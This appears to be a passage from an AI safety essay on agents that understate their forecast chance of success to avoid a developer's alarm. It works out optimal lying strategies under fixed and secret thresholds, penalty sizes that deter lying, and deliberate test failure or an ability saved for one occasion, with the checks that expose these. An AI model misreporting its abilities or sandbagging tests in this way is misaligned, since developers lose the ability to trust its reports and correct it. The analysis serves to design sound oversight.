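Developers can check for understated forecasts by comparing them with results. If an agent forecasts a 79% chance of success on each of 100 runs and succeeds in 90, it has almost certainly understated its chances, because an agent whose true chance was 79% would do that well less than 1% of the time. A cluster of forecasts just below the threshold would be another sign. Developers can learn very little from a single run, since a success is only 1.14 times as likely at 90% as at 79%. And because language models usually overestimate their chances, an agent that began to understate them could appear better calibrated.

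A larger penalty for inaccuracy would make lying less attractive. If carrying on is worth 0.5 to the agent, the necessary increase depends on its real chance of success:

| Real chance of success | Cost of saying 0.79 | Increase in penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.0004 | 1,250 times |
| 0.90 | 0.0121 | 41 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0400 | 12.5 times |

The penalty deters underreporting least when the agent's honest forecast is just above the threshold. This may be tolerable, because a forecast of 0.81 should worry developers only slightly more than one of 0.79, and the penalty more easily deters agents from hiding large rises. Lowering the threshold increases the penalty for lying. If the alarm goes off at 0.5, an agent whose honest forecast is 0.9 has to report 0.49 to avoid it, for a penalty of 0.1681. But a lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

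Another option is to cancel out the agent's interest in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, uses the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is high enough. The forecaster gets a kickback if the ceremony moves. Boutilier proves that the forecaster has no reason to lie if the mayor pays for accuracy and subtracts the kickback from the payment. A developer could similarly subtract the value of carrying on from the agent's reward whenever the agent carries on. If the developer subtracts too much, the agent gains by triggering the alarm, as in the shutdown-seeking designs.

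The developer may not know how much continuing is worth to the agent. The developer sets the rewards during training and can calculate how much continuing is worth in those terms, but the agent may also have other goals that the developer doesn't know about. If the remaining benefit from lying is 0.01, the agent can shift its forecast by up to 0.1, the square root of 0.01, before a squared-error penalty exceeds that benefit. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) uses a model with audits to construct scoring rules that discourage forecasters from manipulating outcomes. However, an agent that wants to avoid the alarm also cares about the decision itself.

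Boutilier adds that keeping the threshold secret reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer draws a new threshold between 0.5 and 1 for each run, with every value equally likely, and a sealed copy shows how each run would have ended. If an agent has a 90% chance of success and values carrying on at 0.05, it does best by forecasting 0.85. The alarm then goes off 70% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest forecast. Under the fixed threshold, a forecast of 0.79 would never set it off. But if the agent values carrying on at 0.4, it does best by forecasting 0.5, which never sets off the alarm even when the threshold is secret. For danger tests, Dyer and colleagues similarly suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the threshold is or how long it might be free afterwards.

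### Outside tests

Developers can also test ability directly instead of asking for an estimate. This helps when a critic has drifted, because the test results don't depend on the critic's training data. It helps less when an agent understates its forecasts on purpose, because the same agent has a reason to fail the test. A bad result may therefore show only that the agent didn't use an ability it has, although a good result still shows that it has the ability.

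The agent's ordinary work provides a further check on its estimates. If the parcel robot forecasts a 50% chance of success and succeeds in half of its tests, but delivers 95% of its parcels, the mismatch is obvious. To avoid it, the agent would also have to stop using its new ability at work, which is a far greater sacrifice than giving a false forecast. This check fails if the agent saves the ability for a single occasion, because the ability doesn't affect its work before then.
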